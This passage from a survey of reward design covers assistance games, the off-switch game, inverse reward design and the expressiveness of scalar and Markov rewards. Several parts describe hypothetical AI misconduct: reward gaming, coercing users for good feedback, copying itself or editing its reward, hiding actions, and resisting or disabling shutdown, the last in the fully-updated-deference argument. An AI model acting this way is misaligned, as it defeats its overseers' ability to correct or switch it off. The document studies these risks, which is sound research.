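Byrnes agrees that agents of this kind could become very powerful, but he argues that the proposal wouldn't control them. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force its user to exercise. Adding the user's feedback to the reward doesn't remove the problem, because the agent could pressure the user into giving good feedback. Byrnes takes the two-level scheme to mean choosing weights for perhaps 100 measurements, though he admits that he may have misread a vague description. He argues that a better way of choosing the weights won't help if every choice leads to dangerous behaviour.

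He also points to a failure that can occur even if the reward is right. The agent judges a new plan with its learned value function, which may be wrong about situations unlike those in training. The reward that follows usually corrects the error. But if the agent has copied itself to another computer or edited its reward function, the correction comes after the damage is done. Programmers can normally switch off a misbehaving agent and change its reward, but an agent that plans well enough could foresee this and hide what it is doing.

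The argument about timing seems right, and it applies to any reward that arrives only after the act. It is compatible with Silver and Sutton's claim that trial and error can often correct a bad reward, but "often" isn't enough when some mistakes are permanent. Byrnes's claim that every combination of measurements is dangerous is harder to establish. He supports it with examples, most of which assume an agent that can coerce or deceive its user. Showing people imagined plans in advance, as ReQueST does, would help with timing only if the world model predicts the consequences correctly and people understand them.

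In the comments on Byrnes's post, one reader argued that developers will have to solve much of this problem anyway, because an agent that games its reward will write papers that look good and code that doesn't work. Byrnes answered that a person could press a reward button only after checking the result, for instance once the agent had earned a billion dollars. He thinks this would make such agents profitable but not safe, because it would stop working as soon as an agent could seize the button.

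## Keeping the reward uncertain

Most of the methods so far have the agent treat its reward, whether written or learned, as final. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues at Berkeley think this is the mistake because, as discussed above, a capable agent that plans with a fixed reward may resist correction. They propose that the agent instead keep a probability distribution over possible rewards, as Bayesian IRL does, and continue to treat what people do as evidence about which one is right. This evidence includes demonstrations, attempts to switch the agent off, and even reward functions that people write down.

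### The assistance game

The formal version of this idea is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced under the name in their title. A person $H$ and a machine $R$ act in the same environment:

$$\langle S,\{A^H,A^R\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle$$

The states $S$, transitions $T$ and discount factor $\gamma$ are the same as in an ordinary decision process, but each player has its own set of actions. Both players receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, which depends on parameters $\theta$ from a set $\Theta$. Only the person knows $\theta$, and the machine starts with the prior $P_0$. For a taxi, $\theta$ might be how much this passenger minds lateness compared with hard braking.

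The machine aims to maximize the person's reward without adopting the person's desires. If someone wants coffee every morning, the machine should learn to bring it, but it shouldn't want coffee itself.

Sharing a reward also gives the person a reason to teach the machine. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose that $\theta=0.48$ and that the machine initially considers all values equally likely. A person who ignored the machine would make two staples, worth 1.04. The machine would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the machine infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each,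 worth 50, for a total of 51.

IRL assumes that the expert does the task as efficiently as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is generally not the best way to teach, even when the learner expects the expert to act that way.

Finding the best pair of policies is hard because the machine has to plan without knowing $\theta$. The same paper shows that the machine needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for $\theta$. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games the two players repeat many times. The players earn at least $1-1/e$, or about 63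 percent, of what the best joint policies would earn, minus a shortfall per round that shrinks towards zero. Guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

### Why an uncertain agent accepts correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a single decision. A machine can take an action at once, switch itself off for a reward of zero, or propose the action and let a person either approve it or switch the machine off.

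Russell illustrates the game with an assistant that is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant believes that the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, Alice approves 60 percent of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets zero. Asking is therefore worth $0.6\times 30=18$. If $U$ is the value of the action, the advantage of asking is

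$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)\;\geq\;0$$

Asking Alice has positive value whenever the assistant thinks the action might be either good or bad, provided she always decides correctly. Asking works because the assistant learns from her refusal about what it is trying to maximize.

The advantage of asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers a range from −10 to 90, where booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth points out that the assistant might also mishear the answer. If this happens with probability $e$, asking is worth $40.5-41e$, so the assistant should book without asking once $e$ exceeds about 1.2 percent. With the original range, asking remains better up to an error rate of about 31 percent.

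Sometimes a machine is right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, but the same reasoning would lead an overconfident car to ignore a competent adult. Making the car as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because a car that unsure of what people want wouldn't be much use.

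Neth also questions whether an AI would always value information. The proof assumes that the AI maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. But an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to learn, since evidence can mislead. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general. So an AI isn't guaranteed to value information, but these objections don't show that a well-built assistant would often refuse to ask.

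### The lava that nobody mentioned

A designer who writes a reward function usually has particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written function as evidence about what the designer wanted in those situations. They assume that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in training. If $w^*$ are the true weights and $\tilde w$ the written ones, then

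$$P(w^*\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;\frac{e^{\beta\,w^*\cdot\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the vector of feature totals that the written reward produces in training, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The term $\tilde Z(w^*)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written.

Their example is a robot whose designer expects it to meet only grass and dirt, and so writes a reward with no term for lava. The reward is −1 per step and a further −3 per step on grass. Suppose the training map has a four-step path to the target with two steps on grass, and a six-step path entirely on dirt. The robot takes the dirt path.

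The robot considers six possible true rewards, all equally likely at first. Grass costs either 3 or nothing, and lava is worth −50, 0 or +50. To keep the arithmetic short, let $\beta=1$ and suppose the designer could have written only this function or one that leads to the grass path. If grass really costs 3, the dirt path is worth −6 and the grass path −10, so the designer would choose this function with a probability of 98 percent. If grass costs nothing, the grass path is worth −4, and the probability is 12 percent. The posterior is:

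| | Lava −50 | Lava 0 | Lava +50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grass costs 3** | 29.7% | 29.7% | 29.7% |
| **Grass costs nothing** | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The robot has learned that grass is probably bad, but it has learned nothing about lava, because every value for lava leads to the same behaviour on a map without lava. A robot that took the written reward function literally would treat lava as known to be harmless.

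The robot has to choose between a four-step path that crosses one cell of lava and an eight-step detour on dirt. If it plans for the average reward, it crosses the lava, because the average value of lava is zero and the short path scores −4 against −8 for the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst reward it still considers plausible. Crossing the lava could then bring a reward of −54, so the robot takes the detour. It would also avoid a pot of gold that the designer had forgotten to mention. The researchers acknowledge this drawback and suggest that the robot ask the designer instead.

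In simulations, this method sent the robot into lava less often than taking the written reward literally did. It helped even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers for each cell, although it did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into grass, dirt or target. It also helped when two sensors' readings matched in training but differed later, much as the score and progress round the course diverged in CoastRunners. None of the experiments used rewards written by real designers, whose mistakes may follow patterns that the formula doesn't capture.

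### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers had only solved assistance games with about twenty or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces one with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells with ten types of block, but only the person can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

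The researchers first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that learns without planning. Early in training, an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly puts blocks in the wrong place, so PPO learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and adding a bonus for correct blocks helped slightly.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. Its neural network has four outputs: the probabilities of good next actions, the value of the current situation, the probability of each type of block in each cell of the finished house, and the person's likely next action. The last two let it search ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, as MuZero does. For an imagined pair of actions leading to a history $h'$, it estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals:

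$$\hat R=\sum_\theta R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta\mid h')$$

If the network assigns a 70 percent chance that an empty cell should hold a brick, placing one is worth $0.7-0.3=0.4$ points. At 40 percent, it is worth −0.2, and the assistant does better by waiting and watching. The network learns to make these predictions from practice games with a simulated person, where the training program has access to the real plan.

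On houses the assistants had never seen, with a simulated person who had learned from recordings of real players, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best tuned PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning off the search after training made no difference, so AssistanceZero's advantage didn't come from extra computation during the game.

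Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant on real people. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, once alone and once each with AssistanceZero, an expert human helper, and an assistant that had learned to imitate such a helper. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it handled corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

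The study doesn't compare AssistanceZero with RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues considered hard to apply because people would have to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. The game also makes the reward unusually easy to infer. The researchers gave participants a plan and gave the assistant the exact rule for scoring points from a plan, so the true reward was certain to be among the assistant's candidates.

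### Asking when the answer is worth it

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with messages as the actions and a description of the user's task as $\theta$. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the judge would see the task description, the assistant would gain less by convincing the user that it had succeeded when it hadn't. The judge would still be a learned reward, so it would get some cases wrong.

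*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models without further training. Its assistant, REVOIR, writes down several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action, as in the hotel calculation. Unlike that calculation, REVOIR also counts the effort of reading and answering a question, and it asks only if the expected improvement outweighs that effort.

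In one test, the assistant had to cook for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering test, REVOIR was the only method that sought less clarification overall when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask less the more they reasoned, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to consider whether they had understood the question. Language models played all the users, so we don't yet know how well REVOIR works with real people.

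### What the assistant assumes about people

As in IRL, a wrong behavioural model can cause serious errors, as theorems discussed below show more precisely. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models with real players, who completed 80 percent of a house in ten minutes. A model trained only to imitate them completed 41 percent in the same time, while one trained only to maximize reward completed 79 percent in three minutes. A model that combined imitation with search came closest, completing 75 percent in ten minutes, and they used it to train the assistant for their study with real people.

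A plausible model can even make a machine impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, shape A requires the next block to go at the side, while shape B allows it at the side or on top. A robot using ordinary IRL assumes that the person is simply building efficiently. If it starts with a probability $b$ for shape A and sees a block at the side, its new probability is at most

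$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

With $b=0.25$, this is 0.4, so the robot still builds B. A block on top would only confirm B, so the person can't get shape A built at this point.

The robot can solve this by treating the move as a message. Someone who wanted B would put the block on top to make that clear, so the robot concludes that a person who puts it at the side wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning identifies the goal in one step for a class of games in which each goal has a distinguishing action. Critics worry that the method fails if people don't choose their actions as messages. The researchers reply that it at least makes the robot respond more strongly to what people do. That probably helps when the robot starts out overconfident, but a person who puts a block at the side without thinking could end up with the wrong shape.

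### When the agent thinks it knows enough

The best-known objection to the whole approach comes from *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. Suppose an AI has narrowed the true reward down to two candidates and sees people moving to switch it off. A compromise between the candidates would score 40 on either. If the AI lets them switch it off, the people, who know which candidate is right, will reach 60 on that one. Allowing the shutdown is therefore better than compromising. But the AI could score higher still, perhaps 90, by preventing the shutdown, studying people until it knows which candidate is right, and then pursuing that one far more effectively than they could.

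Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed a version of this problem themselves. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself.

Whether this is a disaster depends on whether the true reward is among the candidates. If it is, the score of 90 is what people would want, and switching the AI off would be a mistake. Defenders of assistance games conclude that the problem is a bad prior, not learning itself. But people want an off switch because they don't know how to write a prior that reliably leads to the true reward, and so may have got the prior wrong.

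Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as a dispute between Russell's centre at Berkeley and MIRI, the research organization associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky. It gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, but it will make paperclips whatever the colour turns out to be.

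A more modest defence is that an AI may take a long time to learn everything it can, and research on human decisions could keep improving the prior in the meantime. This seems reasonable for assistants that still have much to learn from their users. It is much less reassuring for a system that can foresee its eventual conclusions, because such a system might resist correction from the start.

### When the true reward isn't on the list

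Inverse reward design has the same weakness on a smaller scale. If the robot in the lava example sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, there may be no weighted sum of those colours close to what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that the robot has a prior over rewards and can feasibly update it. But if that prior gives a reward zero probability, nothing people do can raise it.

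In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how a simple programming error can have the same effect. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has mistyped the sign, so that the AI values the risky action at $2+52\theta$. The faulty AI then prefers the risky action whatever it learns about $\theta$. There is a 5 percent chance that the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1, in which case the person loses 50 points. The expected loss from this is 2.5 points, more than the 2 points that the person can gain at best. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no reason to obey it.

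If programmers instead hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can earn 0.9 points on average by ordering the safe action and switching off any AI that does something else. This fails if the AI can find a way to avoid the switch. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on one small module that people can verify, rather than on the whole prior and reward being right. That seems sensible, and engineers could add such a module to an assistant that is also uncertain about its reward.

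Steven Byrnes, who criticized Silver and Sutton's proposal, also doubts that IRL or assistance games would help with the advanced agents that worry him, though he isn't certain. Such an agent would learn its own model of the world from scratch, and nothing in that model would be labelled as a person or as what a person values. Somebody would have to find those parts before the agent could use them to infer a reward. Byrnes also suspects that algorithms compatible with IRL would be much less powerful than the brain-like ones he expects, and he isn't convinced that superintelligence would be much safer if it wanted whatever a particular person wants at the moment. AssistanceZero didn't face the labelling problem because its designers built in the assumptions that a goal is a grid of blocks and that the other player is trying to build it.

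## Whether one number can express a goal

In an assistance game, the machine is uncertain which reward is right, but every candidate reward is a single number per step. Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms and reward models also produce a single number. If such a number can't express some goals, more evidence about what people want won't help these methods learn those goals.

Requiring a reward to be scalar is different from requiring it to be Markov. A scalar reward is a single number, while a Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. A single number that depends on everything since the start of the episode is therefore scalar but not Markov. Some well-known objections to scalar rewards are objections to Markov rewards, and giving the agent a better memory answers them.

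### The case for one number

Sutton's reward hypothesis, which he stated in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes that an agent maximizing a single reward in a rich enough environment would acquire perception, language, social skills and the other abilities we associate with intelligence. This second hypothesis is about what an agent learns while pursuing a goal rather than which goals a reward can express.

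The main example in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero. Earlier research on Go had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, and combining the resulting skills was difficult. AlphaZero learned all these skills together from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. A single reward also determines in advance how to resolve conflicts that an agent with several objectives would still have to decide.

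Silver and colleagues also argue that scalar rewards are flexible. A single number can combine several weighted objectives, balance short-term and long-term outcomes, or reflect an attitude to risk. It can also be based on people's reactions, and so represent goals that people recognize but can't define. AlphaZero is limited evidence for this flexibility, because winning at Go was already a single, well-defined goal.

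### Five axioms

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is the record of everything the agent observed and did. A plan can turn out in several ways, so the preferences must also cover lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. The notation $A\succsim B$ means lottery $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $A\sim B$ means they are equally good.

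The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. For the taxi company, they amount to this:

- Completeness: the company can compare any two lotteries. It may find a late ride and a bumpy ride equally bad, but it can't call them incomparable.
- Transitivity: if the company prefers a smooth ride to a fast one and a fast ride to a cheap one, it prefers the smooth ride to the cheap one.
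- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which is better. If the company prefers the motorway to the back road, it still does when there is a 10 percent chance that the passenger will cancel either way.
- Continuity: if $A\succsim B\succsim C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$. With arriving, staying parked and crashing as the three outcomes, the company must have a break-even risk of crashing.

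Knox and colleagues' test in the first section calculated this break-even risk.

The fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, is about what happens when an extra step $t$ comes before the rest of a history. Write $t\cdot A$ for lottery $A$ with this step in front. For each step there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 that, whatever $A$ and $B$ are, makes the company indifferent between two gambles. The first gamble gives $t\cdot A$ with probability $1/(1+\gamma(t))$ and otherwise $B$. The second is the same with $A$ and $B$ swapped. If $u$ is the company's utility, this means that

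$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big]$$

A pothole at the start of a ride can make the whole ride worse, but it can't reverse the company's preference between two ways of continuing or make the difference between them larger.

The passenger who minds the second hard brake more than the first violates this axiom. Suppose the first hard brake subtracts 1 point and the second subtracts 3. A smooth continuation is then 1 point better than one with a hard brake if there has been no hard brake so far, but 3 points better if there has already been one. This difference would require $\gamma(t)=3$. Even if the axiom allowed that value, it would also triple the importance of arriving on time.

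Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$ represent them through

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The proof is short. The first four axioms give every history a utility, which can be set to zero for the empty history. Let $r(t)$ be the utility of the step $t$ alone. Applying the fifth axiom to a history $h$ and the empty history then gives the formula. The researchers have formalized the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

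The discount can differ from step to step, although most reinforcement learning algorithms don't allow this. It could be 1 while the taxi is driving and 0 when it arrives, so nothing after the ride counts. With a single fixed discount, a reward can express fewer goals.

Without the fifth axiom, one number is still enough if it can depend on the past. The agent can receive the change in utility that each step brings:

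$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. The first four axioms therefore justify using a scalar, and the fifth lets the reward ignore the past. If the state records whatever matters about the past, such as the number of hard brakes so far, the reward can be Markov again.

The theorem doesn't show that every goal satisfies the axioms. Some philosophers deny that we can always compare values such as justice and mercy, which would violate completeness. Psychologists have also found many ways people's choices violate the theory. Bowling and colleagues answer that the goals people express differ from how they behave in pursuing them. That is a good answer for a designer who can write out a consistent goal, but it helps less when an algorithm has to infer the goal from people's choices.

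### Why keep several numbers

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply to Silver and colleagues that intelligent agents usually have several conflicting objectives and should keep a separate reward for each. One reason to keep the rewards separate is that people change their minds about the trade-offs.

Suppose a taxi has learned two driving styles. The brisk style scores 8 for punctuality and 2 for comfort, while the gentle style scores 5 and 6. If comfort counts half as much as punctuality, the brisk style wins by 9 to 8. If a passenger wants comfort to count equally, the gentle style wins by 11 to 10. A taxi that has kept the four scores can switch at once, but one that has stored only the totals of 9 and 8 can't calculate the new totals.

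Separate scores also make decisions easier to explain. They show that the taxi gave up 3 points of punctuality to gain 4 points of comfort, which totals of 11 and 10 would not show.

These are good reasons to keep several numbers during learning, but they don't show that one number can't express the goal at any given moment. In this example, each passenger's wishes are still a weighted sum. Silver and Sutton's later proposal likewise combines many measurements into a single reward.

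Vamplew and colleagues also argue that animals have several drives that one signal could not combine. For example, pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) also criticize the reward hypothesis, but they concede that having several drives doesn't defeat it, because a fixed formula can combine them. If the drives' importance depends on how hungry the animal is, hunger can be part of the state. They object instead that many drives are limits to stay within, such as a safe range of body temperature, rather than quantities to maximize.

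A more serious problem is that a weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose three driving policies have these scores for punctuality and comfort:

| Policy | Punctuality | Comfort | Worse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With nonnegative weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the compromise scores $0.4(w_1+w_2)$. This is at most 0.8 times the larger weight, while either the fast or the smooth policy scores the larger weight itself. So no such weighted sum picks the compromise, even though no other policy in the table beats it on both scores. A rule that maximizes the worse of the two scores in each ride does pick it.

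But the taxi could toss a coin before each ride to choose between the fast and smooth policies. It would then average 0.5 on both speed and smoothness, which is more than the compromise scores on either. The coin toss is best if the company cares about the worse of the two averages, but it doesn't help if the company cares about the worse score in each ride, because every ride still scores zero on either speed or smoothness.

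Averages make sense for a cost like electricity, where the company pays only the yearly total, but less sense for comfort, because one passenger's smooth ride does not help another who has been sick.

The choice also determines whether a scalar reward can express the goal. If the company values each ride by the worse of its comfort and punctuality scores, every history has a utility and the first four axioms hold. The fifth fails because the value of extra comfort depends on how punctual the ride has been. Adding the running scores to the state makes the fifth axiom hold, so the example is a counterexample to weighted sums but not to scalar rewards in general.

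If the company judges a policy by the worse of its two averages, its preferences violate independence. The fast and smooth policies both score zero, so independence requires a coin toss between them to be equally bad, but the company prefers the coin toss. Adding memory doesn't help, because under any scalar reward a coin toss between two policies earns the average of their expected returns, which can't be more than the better of the two.

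### When the past matters

The best-known example of a goal that no Markov reward can express comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). The environment has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state, with either pairing acceptable.

Suppose a taxi shuttles between an airport and a university, and can take the motorway or the back road each way. The company wants it to use each road once per round trip to collect traffic data. The state records only which end the taxi is at. Let $V_{MB}$ be the value of taking the motorway from the airport and the back road from the university, and name the other policies in the same way. Both roads lead to the same place, so the choice at one end doesn't affect the rewards available at the other. It follows that

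$$V_{MB}+V_{BM}=V_{MM}+V_{BB}$$

Both sides include each road from each end exactly once, so the two acceptable policies on the left can't both be better than the two unacceptable ones on the right. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the unacceptable ones must be optimal too.

Bowling and colleagues trace this to the fifth axiom. The company prefers the back road home after taking the motorway out, but prefers the motorway home after taking the back road out, so the first step reverses its preference. If the state includes a memory of the last road taken, a reward of 1 for choosing the other road fully expresses the goal.

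Adding a second reward is another way to fix the problem. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives a reward of $(1,-1)$ for taking the motorway and $(0,0)$ for the other action. A policy passes if its first total is at least 2 and its second is at least −8. With a discount of 0.9, always taking the motorway gives totals of 10 and −10, which fails the second condition, and never taking it gives zeros, which fails the first. The acceptable policies give totals of about $(5.3,-5.3)$ and $(4.7,-4.7)$, which meet both conditions.

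Miura proves that enough rewards with thresholds can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy visits states and takes actions at the same rates as an unacceptable one. But a taxi that tosses a coin at each end to choose its road has average totals of 5 and −5, so it also passes both thresholds. It uses the same road both ways on half its round trips, which the company doesn't want. Adding memory solves this task better than adding a second reward.

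To see how common such problems are, Abel and colleagues developed an efficient algorithm that either finds a Markov reward expressing a given task or proves that none exists. They ran it on randomly chosen tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some tasks were impossible to express, especially when the acceptable policies differed a lot from each other. The two-state example is therefore not a rare accident, although results from random tasks are weak evidence of how often the problem affects people's actual goals.

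### Risk

Someone may prefer a guaranteed 5 points to a 50 percent chance of 11, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists often represent this with a utility that grows more slowly as the total rises, such as its square root. The guaranteed 5 points then have a utility of 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked whether a new Markov reward could produce such a utility directly. With a fixed discount of at least 0.5, they prove that if two rewards rank all possible trajectories in the same order, the returns must be related by

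$$G_1=bG_2+a,\qquad b>0$$

This rules out square roots, logarithms and the other standard ways of expressing caution. A special reward might still work in one environment where many trajectories are impossible, but it could fail if the environment changed.

The problem is again the fifth axiom, because the value of the next point depends on how many points the agent already has. If the state includes the running total and there is no discounting, the reward can be the change in the square root of that total. The first point then gives a reward of 1, the second gives 0.41, and the rewards add up to the square root of the final total. Silver and colleagues are right that a scalar reward can express caution, but a Markov reward needs extra memory to do it.

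A penalty on variance is harder to represent. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. The researchers attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and fix it by adding memory to the state.

Memory does make the right choice optimal in that example, but a variance penalty also violates independence. Suppose the company subtracts four times the variance from the average. A guaranteed 1 then scores 1 and a guaranteed 0 scores 0, while a coin toss between them scores $0.5-4\times0.25=-0.5$. The company therefore prefers a guaranteed 0 to a coin toss between 0 and 1, even though it prefers 1 to 0. Memory can't make a scalar reward reproduce this ranking, but probably few companies would want it.

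### Limits on averages

Many companies want to limit how often something bad happens. Suppose the taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping late rides to at most 10 percent on average. The motorway earns 10 points per ride, but traffic makes 20 percent of rides late. The back road earns 6 points per ride, and its rides are never late. The motorway breaks the limit, so the company prefers the back road.

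Now suppose that half of all passengers cancel, and a cancelled ride earns nothing and can't be late. The motorway then earns 5 points on average and 10 percent of rides are late, which is within the limit. The back road earns only 3, so the company prefers the motorway. Mixing both options with the same third option, a cancelled ride, has reversed the company's preference, which violates independence.

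When nobody cancels, the best policy is to choose between the two roads by coin toss, which earns 8 points with exactly 10 percent of rides late. This violates continuity as well, because no mixture of the coin toss and the motorway is exactly as good as the back road. The coin toss alone is better than the back road, but any extra chance of the motorway breaks the limit and makes the policy worse.

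The company could try replacing the limit with a penalty for each late ride. If the penalty is 20 points, the motorway scores $10-0.2\times20=6$, the same as the back road. But then every mixture of the two also scores 6, including the motorway alone, which breaks the limit. The taxi would always take the motorway if the penalty were any smaller and never take it if the penalty were any larger, so no penalty makes the coin toss the single best policy.

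Memory helps if the company means that at most 10 of every 100 actual rides may be late. The state can then include the number of late rides so far, and the eleventh can carry a large penalty. Memory doesn't help with a limit on an average, so the company should decide whether its limit applies to the average or to each single history before choosing an algorithm.

Skalse and Abate prove a general result for goals that combine several average returns. A scalar Markov reward can rank all policies in the same order as such a goal only if a weighted sum does:

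$$R(s,a)=\sum_i w_i R_i(s,a)$$

Apart from trivial cases, this excludes maximizing the lowest average, maximizing the number of averages that reach a threshold, and maximizing one average subject to a limit on another. It also excludes strict priorities, where the second objective only breaks ties in the first.

Skalse and Abate's requirement is demanding because the reward has to rank every policy correctly, not just identify the best one. They point out that any deterministic policy that depends only on the present state is optimal under some Markov reward, but constructing the reward this way requires knowing the policy in advance. They also argue that training on complex tasks rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to compare imperfect ones correctly.

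### Safety before everything else

Strict priorities violate only the continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a theorem Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity, a list of numbers can represent them. An agent compares two lists by their first entries and looks at the second entries only if the first are equal, the way a dictionary orders words.

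To show when two numbers are needed, Shakerinava and colleagues introduce an outcome $o^\dagger$ that is infinitely bad. For any safe lotteries $p$ and $q$ and any probability $\varepsilon>0$,

$$\varepsilon o^\dagger+(1-\varepsilon)p\;\prec\;q$$

If a goal ranks the most tedious safe ride above the best possible ride with any chance of crashing, even one in a billion, then no level of risk makes the two rides equally good. Such a goal violates continuity, and adding memory doesn't help.

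The return still follows a familiar formula, but with vectors in place of numbers and a matrix in place of the discount:

$$u(e\cdot\tau)=r(e)+\Gamma(e)\,u(\tau)$$

Here $e$ is an event and $\tau$ is what follows it. The best policies under strict priorities keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary optimal policies, which Shakerinava and colleagues show isn't true of the best policies under constrained objectives.

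People seldom mean strict priorities literally. If safety came before everything else and every ride carried some risk of a crash, the taxi would stay parked. A company that sends out taxis accepts some risk, so a scalar objective with a very large crash penalty seems closer to what it wants. Strict priorities make more sense when the agent can fully meet the first objective, for instance when the first is to finish a task and the second is to finish it quickly.

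In any one environment with a finite number of states and actions, a large enough penalty can also have the same effect as a strict priority, but the size needed depends on the environment. If one route scores 10 points more but raises the chance of a crash by one in a million, the penalty must exceed 10 million points for the taxi to choose the safer route. A city with smaller differences in risk would need a larger penalty.

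### What the agent could have done

Some instructions are about what remains possible. A taxi told to "always be able to get back to a charging station" can comply without going back. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal tasks and represent them with a reward $R^\Diamond(s,a,\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the environment's transition function.

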